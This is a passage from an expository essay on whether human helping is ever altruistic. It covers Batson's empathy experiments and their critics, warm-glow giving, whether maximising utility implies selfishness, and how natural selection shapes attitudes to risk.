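People who feel empathy might help because they want to be proud of themselves. If so, they should be disappointed when the problem disappears before they can help. In another of the 1988 experiments, participants expected to be able to save someone from electric shocks without sacrificing anything. Half then learned that they would not get the chance. Separately, half of all participants learned that the threat of shocks had gone.

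Participants with high empathy felt better when the other person escaped the shocks, whether or not they had helped bring this about. Those who lost the opportunity to help felt worse if the person still faced the shocks. This is also some evidence against Stich's suggestion that people may help in order to obey a norm, because someone who wanted only to do what a norm requires would have had nothing to regret once she could no longer help. The participants' moods don't prove what would have motivated them to help, but they do suggest that the participants cared about the outcome.

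A selfish person could also care about the outcome, if she helps in order to share the other person's joy. Kyle Smith and colleagues proposed this in 1989. To test it, Batson's team told participants that a person in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being better off by a second interview, then let them choose between hearing that interview and hearing one with somebody else. People who wanted to share the joy should have been keener to hear from that person again when improvement was more likely. Participants with high empathy were keener than others overall, but they were no keener when improvement was more likely.

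Smith and colleagues had tried a different test, telling some participants that they would never find out whether their help had worked. Empathy was still associated with helping in the planned comparison, but the researchers disregarded this result because a check on their procedure had failed. When they instead grouped participants by the feelings they reported, empathy made no difference to whether people helped without feedback, which fit the researchers' explanation. Batson and Shaw doubted that measure but agreed that the experiment was largely inconclusive.

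The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. If so, people who expect something else to cheer them up should have less reason to help. In 1988 Mark Schaller and Cialdini reported support for this that they admitted was weak. The amount of help people offered fitted their explanation better, but the proportion who helped fitted Batson's at least as well. In two experiments that Batson's team published the following year, people with high empathy still helped when they expected their mood to improve anyway.

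Cialdini later criticised the experiments for ruling out selfish motives one at a time. Someone free to leave Elaine might have helped because leaving would make them feel guilty, and someone with a good excuse not to help might have done so to relieve their own distress. Each experiment could therefore rule out one selfish motive while another was at work. Batson replied that no known combination of such motives explains all the results. His reply has some force, because an egoist must explain why a different selfish motive takes over each time, and mainly in people who feel empathy. But only an experiment that removed all the selfish motives at once would fully answer the criticism.

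### A sense of oneness

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, proposed that people help those they feel close to because they see part of themselves in them. They asked 90 students to think of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagine that this person had just been evicted. The students said how much they would help, with options ranging from nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free. They also rated their empathy. To measure "oneness", the researchers had them choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and say how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the other person.

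Helping correlated 0.45 with empathy and 0.76 with oneness. After the researchers controlled for oneness and other feelings, empathy no longer predicted helping. Oneness by itself accounted for 30% of the variation in helping, and empathy for less than 0.5%. The pattern was the same in two further studies with different students and situations, which included taking in orphaned children and helping someone make a phone call.

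The result raises doubts about whether empathy causes helping. Batson's team replied the same year, criticising the method and reporting two new experiments in which empathy clearly affected helping. Cialdini's group answered in *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping* (Neuberg and colleagues, 1997) that Batson's team had failed to measure the alternatives properly and that empathy alone leads at best to superficial help. Since Cialdini's participants only said what they would do, his studies are weaker evidence about helping that requires sacrifice than Batson's experiments, in which people expected to receive real shocks.

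Even if oneness causes helping, the helping need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sophia, who at 30 saves money for herself at 70. She is benefiting herself because she and the older woman are the same person. A student who chooses overlapping circles to represent himself and his brother doesn't believe that they are the same person. He may help because he loves his brother and wants him to have somewhere to live.

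Cialdini and colleagues also used Hamilton's theory to argue that the "self" in self-interest can lie partly in another person's body, because the two people share genes. They again confuse why a desire evolved with what the desire is for.

### Larger samples and younger helpers

Most of these experiments had few participants, and psychologists have since found that many results from small studies cannot be reproduced. William McAuliffe and colleagues repeated the basic test online with 680 people in 2018, after publishing their plan. They found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. But they also found that asking people to imagine someone's feelings may add little or nothing to their empathy, while asking them to remain objective, the usual instruction for the comparison group, reduces it. The Janet experiment may therefore show that detachment makes people less helpful,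 rather than that imagining her feelings makes them more helpful. This does not explain why people who felt empathy still helped when nobody would know if they refused.

Young children have had less time than adults to learn to manage their reputation. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds would cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult had dropped, without a reward or a request, even when it meant leaving a new toy. Some evidence also suggests that rewarding children makes them less likely to help later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes these findings as some support for an early desire to help, but notes that the children may have been praised for helping before, and that nobody has tested selfish explanations for their behaviour as thoroughly as Batson did for adults.

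Earlier work suggested that infants prefer puppets that help others to puppets that hinder them, but a replication by dozens of laboratories, published in 2025, found no such preference. The replication tested how infants judge others rather than whether they want to help, so it doesn't contradict Warneken and Tomasello's result. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson suggested that much of the helping by children and other primates probably does not come from empathy. He thought it might come from selfish motives, or from altruistic motives with a source other than empathy.

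### Giving money

Economists have asked a similar question about donations. A donor may want the recipient to have more, or she may want the pleasure of having given, which James Andreoni called "warm glow". When others give more, a donor who cares only about what the recipient ends up with can give less, but a donor who wants the pleasure of giving still has to give the money herself.

Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie used this difference in *Why Do People Give?* (2017). They matched each participant with a child whose family had suffered a house fire, and let the participant decide how much of a sum of money to spend on books for the child. A foundation also gave a fixed amount, but nobody else would give to that child, so participants could not rely on other donors.

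Suppose that a participant has $46, the foundation gives the child $4, and she gives $20. She keeps $26 and the child gets $24. Now suppose that she has only $40 but the foundation gives $10. If she cares only about her own money and the child's total, she will reduce her gift by the full $6, to $14, because she then keeps $26 and the child gets $24, as before. If she also wants the pleasure of giving, she will reduce it by less.

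When the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and participants' money fell by the same amount, they reduced their own gifts by an average of about 97% of the $6. When the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, the average reduction was about 82% of the $6. Warm glow therefore seems to have influenced giving somewhat, especially when the child was already getting a good deal, but most of the giving came from concern about what the child received.

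This is good evidence against the idea that people give mainly for the pleasure of being donors. It does not rule out every selfish motive, because a hedonist who takes pleasure in knowing that the child has books, whoever paid for them, would reduce her gift in the same way as an altruist.

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had people play prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and games in which one player proposes how to divide money. They used the players' choices to estimate several kinds of preference at once, including concern for others' payoffs and the *Homo moralis* concern with what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They also asked players what they expected others to do, because a selfish player who expects others to act as she does can look like *Homo moralis*.

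Van Leeuwen and Alger found that their subjects differed a great deal and fitted best into two or three groups, each combining *Homo moralis* preferences with attitudes to unequal payoffs in a different way. One person can have several of these concerns, so dividing the subjects into selfish people, altruists and moralists would be misleading. The estimates are specific to the games and do not show which motives lie behind each formula.

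### What remains in dispute

Batson concluded that empathy produces altruistic motives, quoting Sherlock Holmes's remark that whatever remains after eliminating the impossible must be the truth. This argument works only if Batson considered every alternative explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2025 revision says that he has made a strong case against many egoistic explanations but has not shown that altruism exists. His list of alternatives omits the possibility that people help to avoid divine punishment, as well as several explanations that don't involve selfishness.

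Someone may help because she wants to uphold a principle of justice or obey one of the many norms she learned while growing up. She may also help from habit, without any goal at all. Batson wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence for or against the view that people uphold moral principles for their own sake. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of altruism have not begun to rule out the wider range of norms. If people helped Elaine only because a norm required it, egoism would be false, but altruism might be false too.

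Sceptics have often added that egoism is simpler because it explains all behaviour with one kind of terminal goal. Batson and Shaw accept that this would be a good reason to prefer egoism if it explained everything equally well. But a single clear case of altruism would require a theory with more than one kind of goal, and would leave no reason to assume that the doubtful cases are selfish. Sceptics must therefore explain every one of the experiments without appealing to altruism. At present, the simplest explanation of most of them is that people who feel empathy want the other person's need relieved, at least while the feeling lasts.

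These experiments provide little evidence about people's lifelong goals. Most lasted about an hour and involved a stranger. Batson and Shaw expect the altruistic motive to fade if helping requires too much sacrifice, and they note that people can also get rid of it by denying that the person needs help or by thinking less of her. A participant who would take Elaine's shocks might do nothing for strangers during the rest of the year. Parents and old friends may have more lasting goals, but researchers cannot ethically put a child in danger to see what its parents will do.

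The experiments also cannot show where the concern came from. Batson and Shaw think that parents' attachment to their children probably has a genetic basis, and that people can extend it to others, as they do when they adopt. But a participant who had learned to care about others because her parents praised her for it could have treated Elaine the same way.

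## Whether maximising utility means being selfish

An economist could describe the students who offered to take Elaine's electric shocks by giving "take her place" a higher utility than "leave". This description fits a student who wanted to spare Elaine as well as one who wanted to avoid guilt or obey a norm. Many people would still take it to mean that the student was serving herself, because the utility she maximised was her own.

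The expected-utility theorem doesn't imply that someone who maximises utility is selfish. Its axioms concern the pattern of a person's preferences, such as whether they are transitive, and she can rank almost anything. *Homo Socialis* (Gintis and Helbing, 2015) makes this point with an imaginary decision-maker called Alice. The axioms do not imply that she chooses what is good for her or what gives her pleasure, or even that she is "trying" to maximise anything. Gintis and Helbing think a utility function describes Alice's choices in the same way that differential equations can predict the shots of an expert billiards player who has never solved one.

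### Three utility functions

Suppose three women have each inherited $100,000. Each has a sick child and lives near a forest that a developer wants to clear. Each can save the money, spend part of it on better treatment for her child, or spend a larger part on buying land in the forest.

| | Money she keeps | Chance that her child recovers | Chance that the forest survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the money | $100,000 | 50% | 20% |
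| Pay for treatment | $40,000 | 90% | 20% |
| Buy the land | $20,000 | 50% | 80% |

The first woman is an egoist who cares only about what she can spend on herself. Her utility is the money she keeps divided by 100,000, so saving is worth 1 to her, paying for treatment 0.4 and buying the land 0.2, and she saves. The second cares only about her child. Her utility is 1 if the child recovers and 0 if not, so the same options are worth 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, and she pays for treatment. The third cares only that the forest survives. Her utility is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so the options are worth 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and she buys the land.

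All three women satisfy the axioms. The third, for example, ranks lotteries by the forest's chance of survival. She can compare any two chances, and her ranking is transitive because the ordering of numbers is. An even gamble between a 20% and an 80% chance is exactly as good to her as a 50% chance, as Continuity requires. To check Independence, suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets the option she chose or a lottery that gives the forest a 40% chance. Buying the land now then gives the forest a 60% chance overall and saving gives it 30%, so she still prefers to buy. The same checks work for the other two women if we replace the forest's chance of survival with the child's chance of recovery or the average amount of money.

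The third woman's utility function doesn't require her to visit the forest, or even to be alive. A utility function can also combine concerns. A mother who weighted her child's recovery at 0.7 and her money at 0.3 would pay for treatment, because that would be worth 0.75 to her and saving the money would be worth 0.65. If she weighted them equally, she would save the money.

### How "her utility" becomes her benefit

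The step from "she maximises her utility" to "she seeks her own benefit" relies partly on the word "her". The utility function is hers because it describes her preferences, just as a desire belongs to the person who has it, whatever the desire is for. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette finds a similar ambiguity in the word "interest". In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, he describes a woman who wants her husband to be happy and another who pleases her husband only to get something for herself. Both women pursue an interest of their own, but only the second acts from self-interest.

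The word "utility" adds to the confusion. Jeremy Bentham, writing in the late eighteenth century, used it to mean an amount of pleasure. Later economists used it for a number that describes choices, with no reference to pleasure. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen complained that they still used a single preference ordering for too many purposes. He says, in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that this ordering has to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks he ought to do and describe what he does. He adds that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". They matter in the case of the woman who buys the land, because her ordering puts buying first even though she would be better off if she saved.

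The claim that people seek their own material gain is a separate, testable hypothesis. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson calls it payoff maximisation in *Altruism and morality* (2025), where a payoff is an explicit reward, such as money, that the players and the researcher both know. When one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses, a payoff maximiser would accept any offer above zero. Cross-cultural studies that Gintis co-wrote found that people rarely played as this hypothesis predicts, and that how they played could differ greatly between cultures.

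Economists can then try another hypothesis, such as that a responder's utility is her own money minus half the gap between the two players' shares. If the other player offers her $2 out of $10, accepting is worth 2 − ½ × 6 = −1 and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − ½ × 4 = 1, so she accepts. If she refused $4, this function would be wrong too. Gintis (2005) describes a wave of research of this kind, which keeps rational decision theory but lets people care about other players' payoffs and about how the game proceeds. Such a function shows that a person wants something besides money, but not that she is unselfish, because she may refuse $2 to protect her own pride.

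### Description, neural signal or pleasure

What we can learn about someone's goals from a utility function depends on what we mean by utility. In 2024 Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson distinguished three notions of utility, which Robson and Robalino explain.

In the most modest sense of utility, called representational, a utility function only describes choices. An altruistic parent and a hedonistic one who always chose alike would have the same utility function. But the function can be evidence of a parent's goal if it covers choices on which the possible goals would lead to different decisions. Suppose a parent must choose between her child being safe while she believes him dead, and her child being dead while she believes him safe. If she prefers the first, she is not choosing by how she expects to feel. Batson's experiments looked for less extreme choices of the same kind.

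The second notion, substantive utility, is brain activity that represents the value of options and drives choice. Robson and Robalino favour it and cite an experiment by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz (2014), who repeatedly offered two monkeys a choice between a guaranteed amount of juice and an even gamble between two other amounts. For each gamble, they found the guaranteed amount that the monkey valued equally, and used these amounts to construct its utility function. The function correctly predicted the monkey's choices in other gambles. When the monkeys then received juice unexpectedly, neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning and motivation, fired at rates that closely followed their utility functions.

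The match suggests that something in the brain measures the value of a reward, but activity after a reward does not by itself show what caused an earlier choice. Neuroscientists still disagree over whether dopamine mainly helps animals learn or makes them want things. The experiment also involved only two monkeys and one kind of reward.

Even if such a signal drives human choices, people need not want the signal itself. A cook weighing flour wants a certain amount of flour, and she cares about the scale's reading only because it shows how much she has. Similarly, a signal in a parent's brain might rise at the prospect of her child's recovery while her goal is still the recovery. She might also use one signal to compare her child's health with her own comfort without wanting them as means to some third thing. To show that the signal was her terminal goal, we would need evidence that she would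 give up her child's recovery for the signal alone.

The size of the signal may also be a poor guide to how much someone wants a thing. Robson and Robalino argue that because neurons are noisy, the brain should adjust its sensitivity to the range of outcomes a person usually meets, much as an engineer sets the range on a voltmeter. The same $50 could then produce a large response in a poor person and a small one in a rich person, although both wanted money for the same reason.

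The third notion, which Robson and Samuelson put forward more tentatively, is hedonic and treats the activity that drives choice as pleasure. Some evidence suggests that enjoying food and enjoying music involve similar brain circuits, which might let people compare very different things by how pleasant they are. Much of this research concerns opioid receptors, on which the body's own opioids act. But Robson and Robalino also cite a 2017 study in which eating released these opioids whether or not the meal tasted good, so it is doubtful that their release simply measures enjoyment.

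Hedonic utility comes closest to implying egoism. If people choose each option for the pleasure they expect from it, and want that pleasure for its own sake, then all their terminal goals are self-directed. But pleasure could also drive a choice without being its goal. A parent may find the thought of her child's recovery pleasant, and this may move her to act without her thinking of her own future pleasure. Her goal would then be the recovery, and pleasure would be part of the proximate mechanism.

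People also choose things that do not make them as happy as they expected. In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Los Angeles were about as satisfied with their lives as students in Ann Arbor, Michigan, although those in Ann Arbor expected people in Los Angeles to be much more satisfied. Kahneman called the value that guides a choice "decision utility" and the value a person later feels "experienced utility". Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that natural selection may have produced the gap between the two as part of a good design for guiding choices over time. A student who wanted to move to Los Angeles only to be happier should lose interest on learning of Schkade and Kahneman's result, but one who still wanted to go might want to live by the sea for its own sake.

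Robson and Samuelson develop these ideas in a book, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, due from Cambridge University Press about 30 September 2026. Three of its twelve chapters cover how utility adapts to circumstances, and one covers hedonic utility. According to the publisher's description, the book also discusses what a hedonic or measurable utility would mean for welfare economics. The other chapters are mostly about risk and impatience. No chapter title mentions altruism, so the book seems to add more on what utility is than on whose good people want.

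### Gintis and Hodgson

Gintis wanted economists to keep utility maximisation and drop the assumption that people are self-regarding. He and Helbing allow people to value other people's welfare, fairness and the natural environment, and to value honesty or loyalty for its own sake. They say the model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences", and leave the explanation to psychology and evolutionary theory. In *A Trojan Horse for sociology?* (2014), Hodgson objected that people with such preferences would still be maximising their own utility. His 2025 essay extends the criticism.

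Hodgson argues that no behaviour could refute the theory that people maximise utility. If someone takes $4 when she could have had $5, an economist can say that she enjoys losing. If she orders steak one evening and fish the next, the economist can say that she may have seen a report about mad cow disease. Hodgson is right if economists may redescribe the outcomes after every surprise. Gintis and Helbing also recommend redescribing outcomes in some cases. In their example, Alice prefers fish to steak only in restaurants that also serve lobster, because she takes the lobster as a sign that the fish is fresh. They would therefore treat fresh fish and less fresh fish as different outcomes. That seems reasonable, since one can ask Alice about freshness or test her with fish she knows to be fresh. Once the outcomes are fixed, people's choices can contradict the theory, as they do in Allais's example.

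The objection has less force against the other two notions of utility. Hodgson says that nobody can observe utility, and cites Jack Vromen's 2010 conclusion that brain studies had shown only that behaviour was consistent with the theory. The later monkey experiment is harder to dismiss, because it compared a utility function with the firing of neurons. The claim that people always maximise pleasure is also easier to refute, since one person knowingly choosing the less pleasant option would disprove it.

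Hodgson objects that altruists may suffer a net loss, whereas a utility maximiser never willingly accepts a loss of utility. He concludes that a utility maximiser who helps others is "still self-serving". This follows if utility means pleasure or personal benefit, but not if utility describes choices, because what the altruist loses is then money, comfort or safety. A parent who dies saving her child loses everything that benefits her, but the outcome in which the child lives can still have the higher utility. Hodgson's objection is stronger against economists who explain generosity by a warm glow, since they do add a personal reward. He also reports that Gintis said a charitable act might be "self-interested" if the giver gained a warm glow from it, wording that makes it easy to confuse maximising utility with being selfish.

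Hodgson points out that most people would not commit murder even if it went unpunished, because they think it wrong, and he denies that a moral judgment is a kind of preference. Gintis and Helbing can describe such people, because their utility function covers actions as well as results and can give murder a very low utility. But an absolute prohibition conflicts with the Continuity axiom. Suppose a woman would like an extra dollar but would refuse any gamble that carried even the smallest chance of her committing a murder. Continuity requires some gamble between murder and the extra dollar to be exactly as good to her as staying as she is. She finds every such gamble worse, so no expected-utility function fits her choices. The axioms allow her to give avoiding murder very great weight, but not absolute priority.

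Hodgson also thinks the theory misdescribes how people act. When a parent dives into a river to save a child, he says, emotion drives her and the reasons often come later. The example counts against the idea that she calculates her utility, but Gintis and Helbing do not claim that she does. The example would also count against substantive utility if her impulses bypassed any comparison of options in the brain, but the monkey experiment cannot show whether they do.

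Hodgson's strongest point is that predicting the effects of a policy can require knowing people's motives. Suppose that two people pay their taxes in full every year, one because he fears an audit and the other because she thinks she should. The same utility function could describe both records, but if the government abolished audits, only the second would be likely to go on paying. Gintis could correctly answer that utility functions covering a wider range of situations would differ between the two. But someone would have to find out their motives, or observe people without audits, before writing those functions down. Hodgson and Gintis are closer here than they appear, since both hold that the theory does not explain preferences. Hodgson regards that as a reason to demote the theory to a preliminary tool, whereas Gintis made it central to his account of society.

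### Sen on commitment

Sen thought that economists had overlooked commitment as a motive. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that his argument rests on distinguishing commitment from narrow self-interest and sympathy. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of someone who learns that other people are being tortured. If the knowledge makes her sick, her concern is sympathy, because their suffering affects her own welfare. If she feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to help stop it, her concern is commitment.

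This distinction differs from the one between selfish and unselfish terminal goals. The woman who feels sick may want the victims to be safe for their own sake, and her sickness may be a by-product of that concern. The committed woman may want the same thing, or she may want to uphold a principle, which is an impersonal goal.

In another of Sen's examples, a boy invites his friend to choose between a large apple and a small one. The friend takes the large one, and the boy is angry, although he admits he would have taken the small one himself. If he would have done so out of sympathy, wanting his friend to enjoy the large apple, he would have no reason to be angry. Sen concluded that the boy would probably have acted from commitment. Mark Peacock, in *Norms and Commitment*, considers an account in which the boy is following a norm, and discusses Geoffrey Brennan's doubt that the example shows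 commitment. A utility function can describe the boy if the outcomes include who did the choosing. It might assign 2 to taking the small apple himself, 1 to taking the large one, and 0 to his friend leaving him the small one. The same numbers would fit whether he cared about manners, fairness or his reputation.

Sen later went further and argued that people need not be pursuing any goal of their own when they choose. According to Peacock's *Conclusion*, Sen stressed that players who cooperate by following a moral rule do better even by their "true" preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two self-interested players would each earn more if both acted as if they most wanted to cooperate. An economist who saw only their choices would then give mutual cooperation the highest utility, although each player would prefer to exploit the other.

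If utility only describes choices, commitment cannot refute the theory that people maximise it, because the utility function ranks highest whatever a committed person chooses. Sen objects that such a theory cannot distinguish what she chose from what she wanted. If utility is a signal in the brain, commitment might contribute to the signal or override it, and only brain research could show which. If utility is pleasure, a person who acts from commitment and expects to feel worse for it is a counterexample to the theory. An egoist would have to show that she expected to feel even worse, perhaps from guilt, if she did nothing.

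### Goals that refer to oneself

Suppose Ines and Ruth are on a sinking boat with one life jacket, and each has the goal "that I survive". Ines gives a utility of 1 to getting the jacket herself and 0 to Ruth getting it, while Ruth's utilities are the reverse. They have the same selfish goal but rank the outcomes in opposite ways. If both had wanted a forest to survive, they would have agreed about which outcomes were best. Likewise, in the models of evolving preferences, every *Homo oeconomicus* has the same utility function but applies it to his own payoff.

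A goal can refer to oneself without being selfish. Two parents who each want "my child" to recover may compete for the last hospital bed, though each wants to help someone else. Moral commitments can also refer to oneself. Someone committed to not lying may refuse to tell one lie even if it would stop two other people from lying. If she wanted only fewer lies in the world, she would tell it. Philosophers call such concerns agent-relative, and Peacock suggests that Sen's idea of commitment is connected to them.

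We can write a selfish goal as a utility function over states of the world if we identify the person by name or by a detailed description, as in "Ines survives". In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, asks how a human could come to have such a function, since nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. He considers three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent contains such a description from the start, so humans can't be built this way. The second has a utility function that depends only on its own perceptions. The third starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

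The designs that could apply to humans have a different fault, which is that an agent's later choices can conflict with what it wanted earlier. Wei Dai illustrates this in a comment on the post with someone who cares only about her own experiences and is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, she wants that copy to choose the 2 units, because both copies will be her future selves. But the copy feels only its own pleasure, so it takes the 1 unit. She would therefore want to change her goals before the copying. The agent that gradually stops caring about others has a similar problem. Before it learns which of two people it is, it wants whoever gets the choice to give the other person the 2 units, and afterwards it no longer does.

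One reader answered Wei Dai's question by arguing that an agent needs only a way of pointing to itself. A computer can store an instruction to read the data at a certain position on its own disk without storing a description of that data. The instruction still works if someone moves the whole computer, but it finds different data if someone copies it to another machine. A brain could likewise contain the goal "keep this body safe", which refers to Ines's body in Ines's brain and Ruth's body in Ruth's. This seems a good explanation of how a newborn could have a selfish goal, but it doesn't solve the copying problem, because "this body" refers to a different body in each copy.

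Another reply in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from* appeals to selection. In its example, agents start with random ways of helping or harming one another, and each dies when it produces its only descendant, so none has living relatives to help. After some generations, the survivors will mostly be those that help themselves, since small groups that help one another tend to break up when a member dies or when help goes to the wrong agent. This fits the earlier results for hidden preferences and random meetings, but it leaves out the relatives and neighbours that made concern for others spread in other models. Wei Dai answered that he already assumed evolution had made people selfish, to the extent that they are, and was asking how their minds carry out selfish choices, which in Mayr's terms is a question about proximate rather than evolutionary causes.

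## Whether selection produces expected-utility maximisers

The axioms of expected-utility theory let a person want almost anything, but they require her choices among risky options to be consistent. Natural selection can be expected to produce this consistency for some kinds of risk, where inconsistent choices would presumably leave a creature with fewer descendants, but not for others.

### When each animal has its own luck

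Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, imagines an animal that can forage in one of two places. The safe place always yields 5 units of food. The risky place yields 9 units or 1 with equal chance, so it also averages 5. Suppose the number of offspring is the square root of the units of food, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. An animal that chooses the safe place then has about 2.24 offspring, while one that chooses the risky place has 3 or 1, an average of 2. If the population is large and each animal's luck is independent of the others', good and bad luck average out in every generation, so animals that choose the safe place multiply faster and eventually make up almost the whole population.

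Robson and Robalino use this reasoning to connect reproduction with expected utility. Let f(r) be the average number of offspring an animal has if it gets an amount r of food. When risks are independent, selection favours animals that choose the gamble with the highest average f(r). An expected-utility maximiser with f as its utility function would make the same choices.

The best attitude to risk can change with the season. In a hard winter, an animal that needs 8 units of food to survive should go to the risky place, where it has an even chance of surviving, because it would certainly die in the safe one. Robson and Robalino show that populations of animals that detect such changes and adjust will grow faster than populations with a fixed attitude to risk. Selection can therefore favour expected-utility maximisation at any given time without favouring one utility function for life.

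### How closely fitness resembles utility

Okasha starts from an analogy between a rational agent, who picks the option with the highest utility, and natural selection, which favours the trait with the highest fitness. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, divides the analogy into two claims, one of which is that fitness and utility often rank options in the same way, because animals that prefer what helps them reproduce leave more offspring with the same preferences. Schulz accepts a restricted version of this claim, since people also pick up preferences for whatever is popular or entertaining.

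Schulz is much more doubtful about the other claim, that fitness and utility play the same role in their respective theories. Selection works by small improvements, so it can get stuck at a trait that is better than any slight variation on it but worse than a quite different trait. An agent who maximises utility compares all the available options at once.

Also, fitness always measures reproduction, whereas utility can represent pleasure, moral concern or anything else a person's preferences reflect. Prairie dogs facing extreme temperatures might evolve bodies that tolerate them or dig tunnels where the temperature is steadier, and a biologist can compare the two solutions by counting offspring. A woman who wants a new car can spend her savings on one or come to prefer the car she has. Under the standard theory, we cannot tell whether changing her preferences would give her more utility than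 buying the car, because her old and new utility functions have no common unit.

Schulz concludes that selection and utility maximisation lead to the same result only under three conditions. First, the options must rank in the same order by fitness as by utility. Second, the best trait that selection can reach by small steps must be the best trait overall. Third, the case must involve a single utility function, or something, such as the strength of a pleasure, must make different functions comparable.

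### When everyone has the same luck

A predator may catch one animal and miss its neighbour, but a drought affects them all. Economists call the first kind of risk idiosyncratic and the second aggregate. The economist Arthur Robson showed in 1996 that the difference matters for selection even when each individual's chances are the same.

Suppose that one type of animal averages 2.2 offspring in every generation. Another type gambles, and has either 1 or 4 offspring with equal chance. If each gambler's outcome is independent, a large group of gamblers averages 2.5 offspring and outgrows the safe type. If one event in each generation decides the outcome for all of them, the gamblers multiply by 4 in good generations and by 1 in bad ones. After one good and one bad generation, the safe type has grown more, by 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84-fold compared with 4-fold for the gamblers.

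| | Offspring per animal | Descendants per animal after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe type | 2.2 | 2,656 |
| Gamblers with independent luck | 2.5 on average | 9,537 |
| Gamblers with shared luck | 4 or 1 | 1,024, if five generations are good and five bad |

Gamblers who share their luck would still have an average of 9,537 descendants each across all possible runs of luck, but a few very lucky runs account for most of that average. To beat the safe type over ten generations, the gamblers need at least six good generations, which has a probability of about 38%. Over a hundred generations, they need at least 57 good ones, and the probability falls to about 10%.

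A gambler faces an even chance of 1 or 4 offspring, whether luck is independent across individuals or shared. A utility function that depends only on her own offspring must therefore rank the gamble and the safe option the same way in both cases. But selection favours the gamble when luck is independent and the safe option when luck is shared.

If all risks were shared, the logarithm of the number of offspring would serve as a utility function. It would rank the safe option higher, because the average of log 1 and log 4 is log 2, which is less than log 2.2. If all risks were independent, the number of offspring itself would serve. But most real risks are partly shared, and Okasha notes that no utility function of a creature's own offspring then ranks the options correctly in every case.

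He illustrates this with an example from Robson. In the first gamble, there is an equal chance that everybody has 9 offspring or that everybody has 1. In the second, each individual independently has an equal chance of having 8.5 or 1. Anyone who cared only about her own number of offspring would choose the first, since it gives her more if she is lucky and the same if she is not. But in the long run a population that takes the first gamble grows by a factor of 3 per generation, while one that takes the second grows by a factor of 4.75, so selection favours individuals who choose the second.

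### Comparing oneself with the population

In 2001 the economist Philip Curry proposed that such choices can fit expected-utility theory if a creature's utility depends on how many offspring it has relative to the population average. An extra offspring is then worth more when others have few, because it makes up a larger share of the next generation.

For example, when luck is shared in the gamble between 1 and 4 offspring, a type in which about 31% of members gamble in each generation does better than one that always gambles or always plays safe. Biologists call this bet-hedging. The mixed type averages 2.75 offspring per animal in good generations and 1.83 in bad ones, so in the long run it grows about 2.25-fold per generation.

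In a population of this type, a gambler has 1.45 times the average in a good generation (4/2.75) and 0.55 times the average in a bad one (1/1.83), for a mean of 1. The safe option also has a mean of 1, so a creature with Curry's utility function is indifferent between them, and the mixture is stable. If the gamble's outcome were independent of everyone else's, its mean would be about 1.14, and the creature would take it. The same utility function thus gives the right answer for both kinds of risk, but it depends on what happens to everyone else.

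A creature would make the same choices if it counted only its own offspring but treated bad generations as more likely than they are. If it gave the bad outcome a weight of 60%, the gamble would be worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, the same as the safe option. Okasha therefore thinks evolution is more closely linked to the theories economists developed after Allais criticised expected utility. In many of these, people weight outcomes by something other than their true probabilities.

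These theories also distinguish two reasons for caution. Okasha retells a story in which a professional gambler prefers one copy of a book to an even chance of three copies or none. When an economist calls him cautious, he answers that he has no use for a second copy. His reason is like that of the animal for which each extra bit of food adds fewer offspring. An animal that avoids a shared gamble over offspring has a different reason, because the variation itself slows its type's growth.

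Curry's solution requires animals to keep track of how many offspring others have, which Okasha doubts most could do. If selection could produce only creatures that care about their own food, sex and offspring, he expects some of their choices to violate the axioms.

Selection might also give different individuals different attitudes to risk. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, measure caution on a scale where 0 means a person considers only the average outcome and higher numbers mean more caution. They find that a population spread evenly between 0 and 2 comes close to the best response to shared risk. In the example above, someone at 0.6 would find the gamble and the safe 2.2 equally good. The 30% of people below 0.6 would gamble, close to the ideal 31%. Each person could then be an expected-utility maximiser, although no single utility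 function would describe them all.

### Births, deaths and ages

In Robson's model, reproduction happens in whole generations. Shared risk matters less if reproduction is continuous. Suppose that each family grows by either 1% or 3% in a short period, with equal odds. If luck is independent across families, the population grows by 2%. If all families share the same luck, its long-run average growth is about 1.995%. The difference disappears as the periods get shorter. Robatto and Szentes built a continuous model in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*. They separate gradual variation in birth and death rates from natural disasters, which reduce the population suddenly. In their model, ordinary expected utility can represent the best response to the gradual variation.

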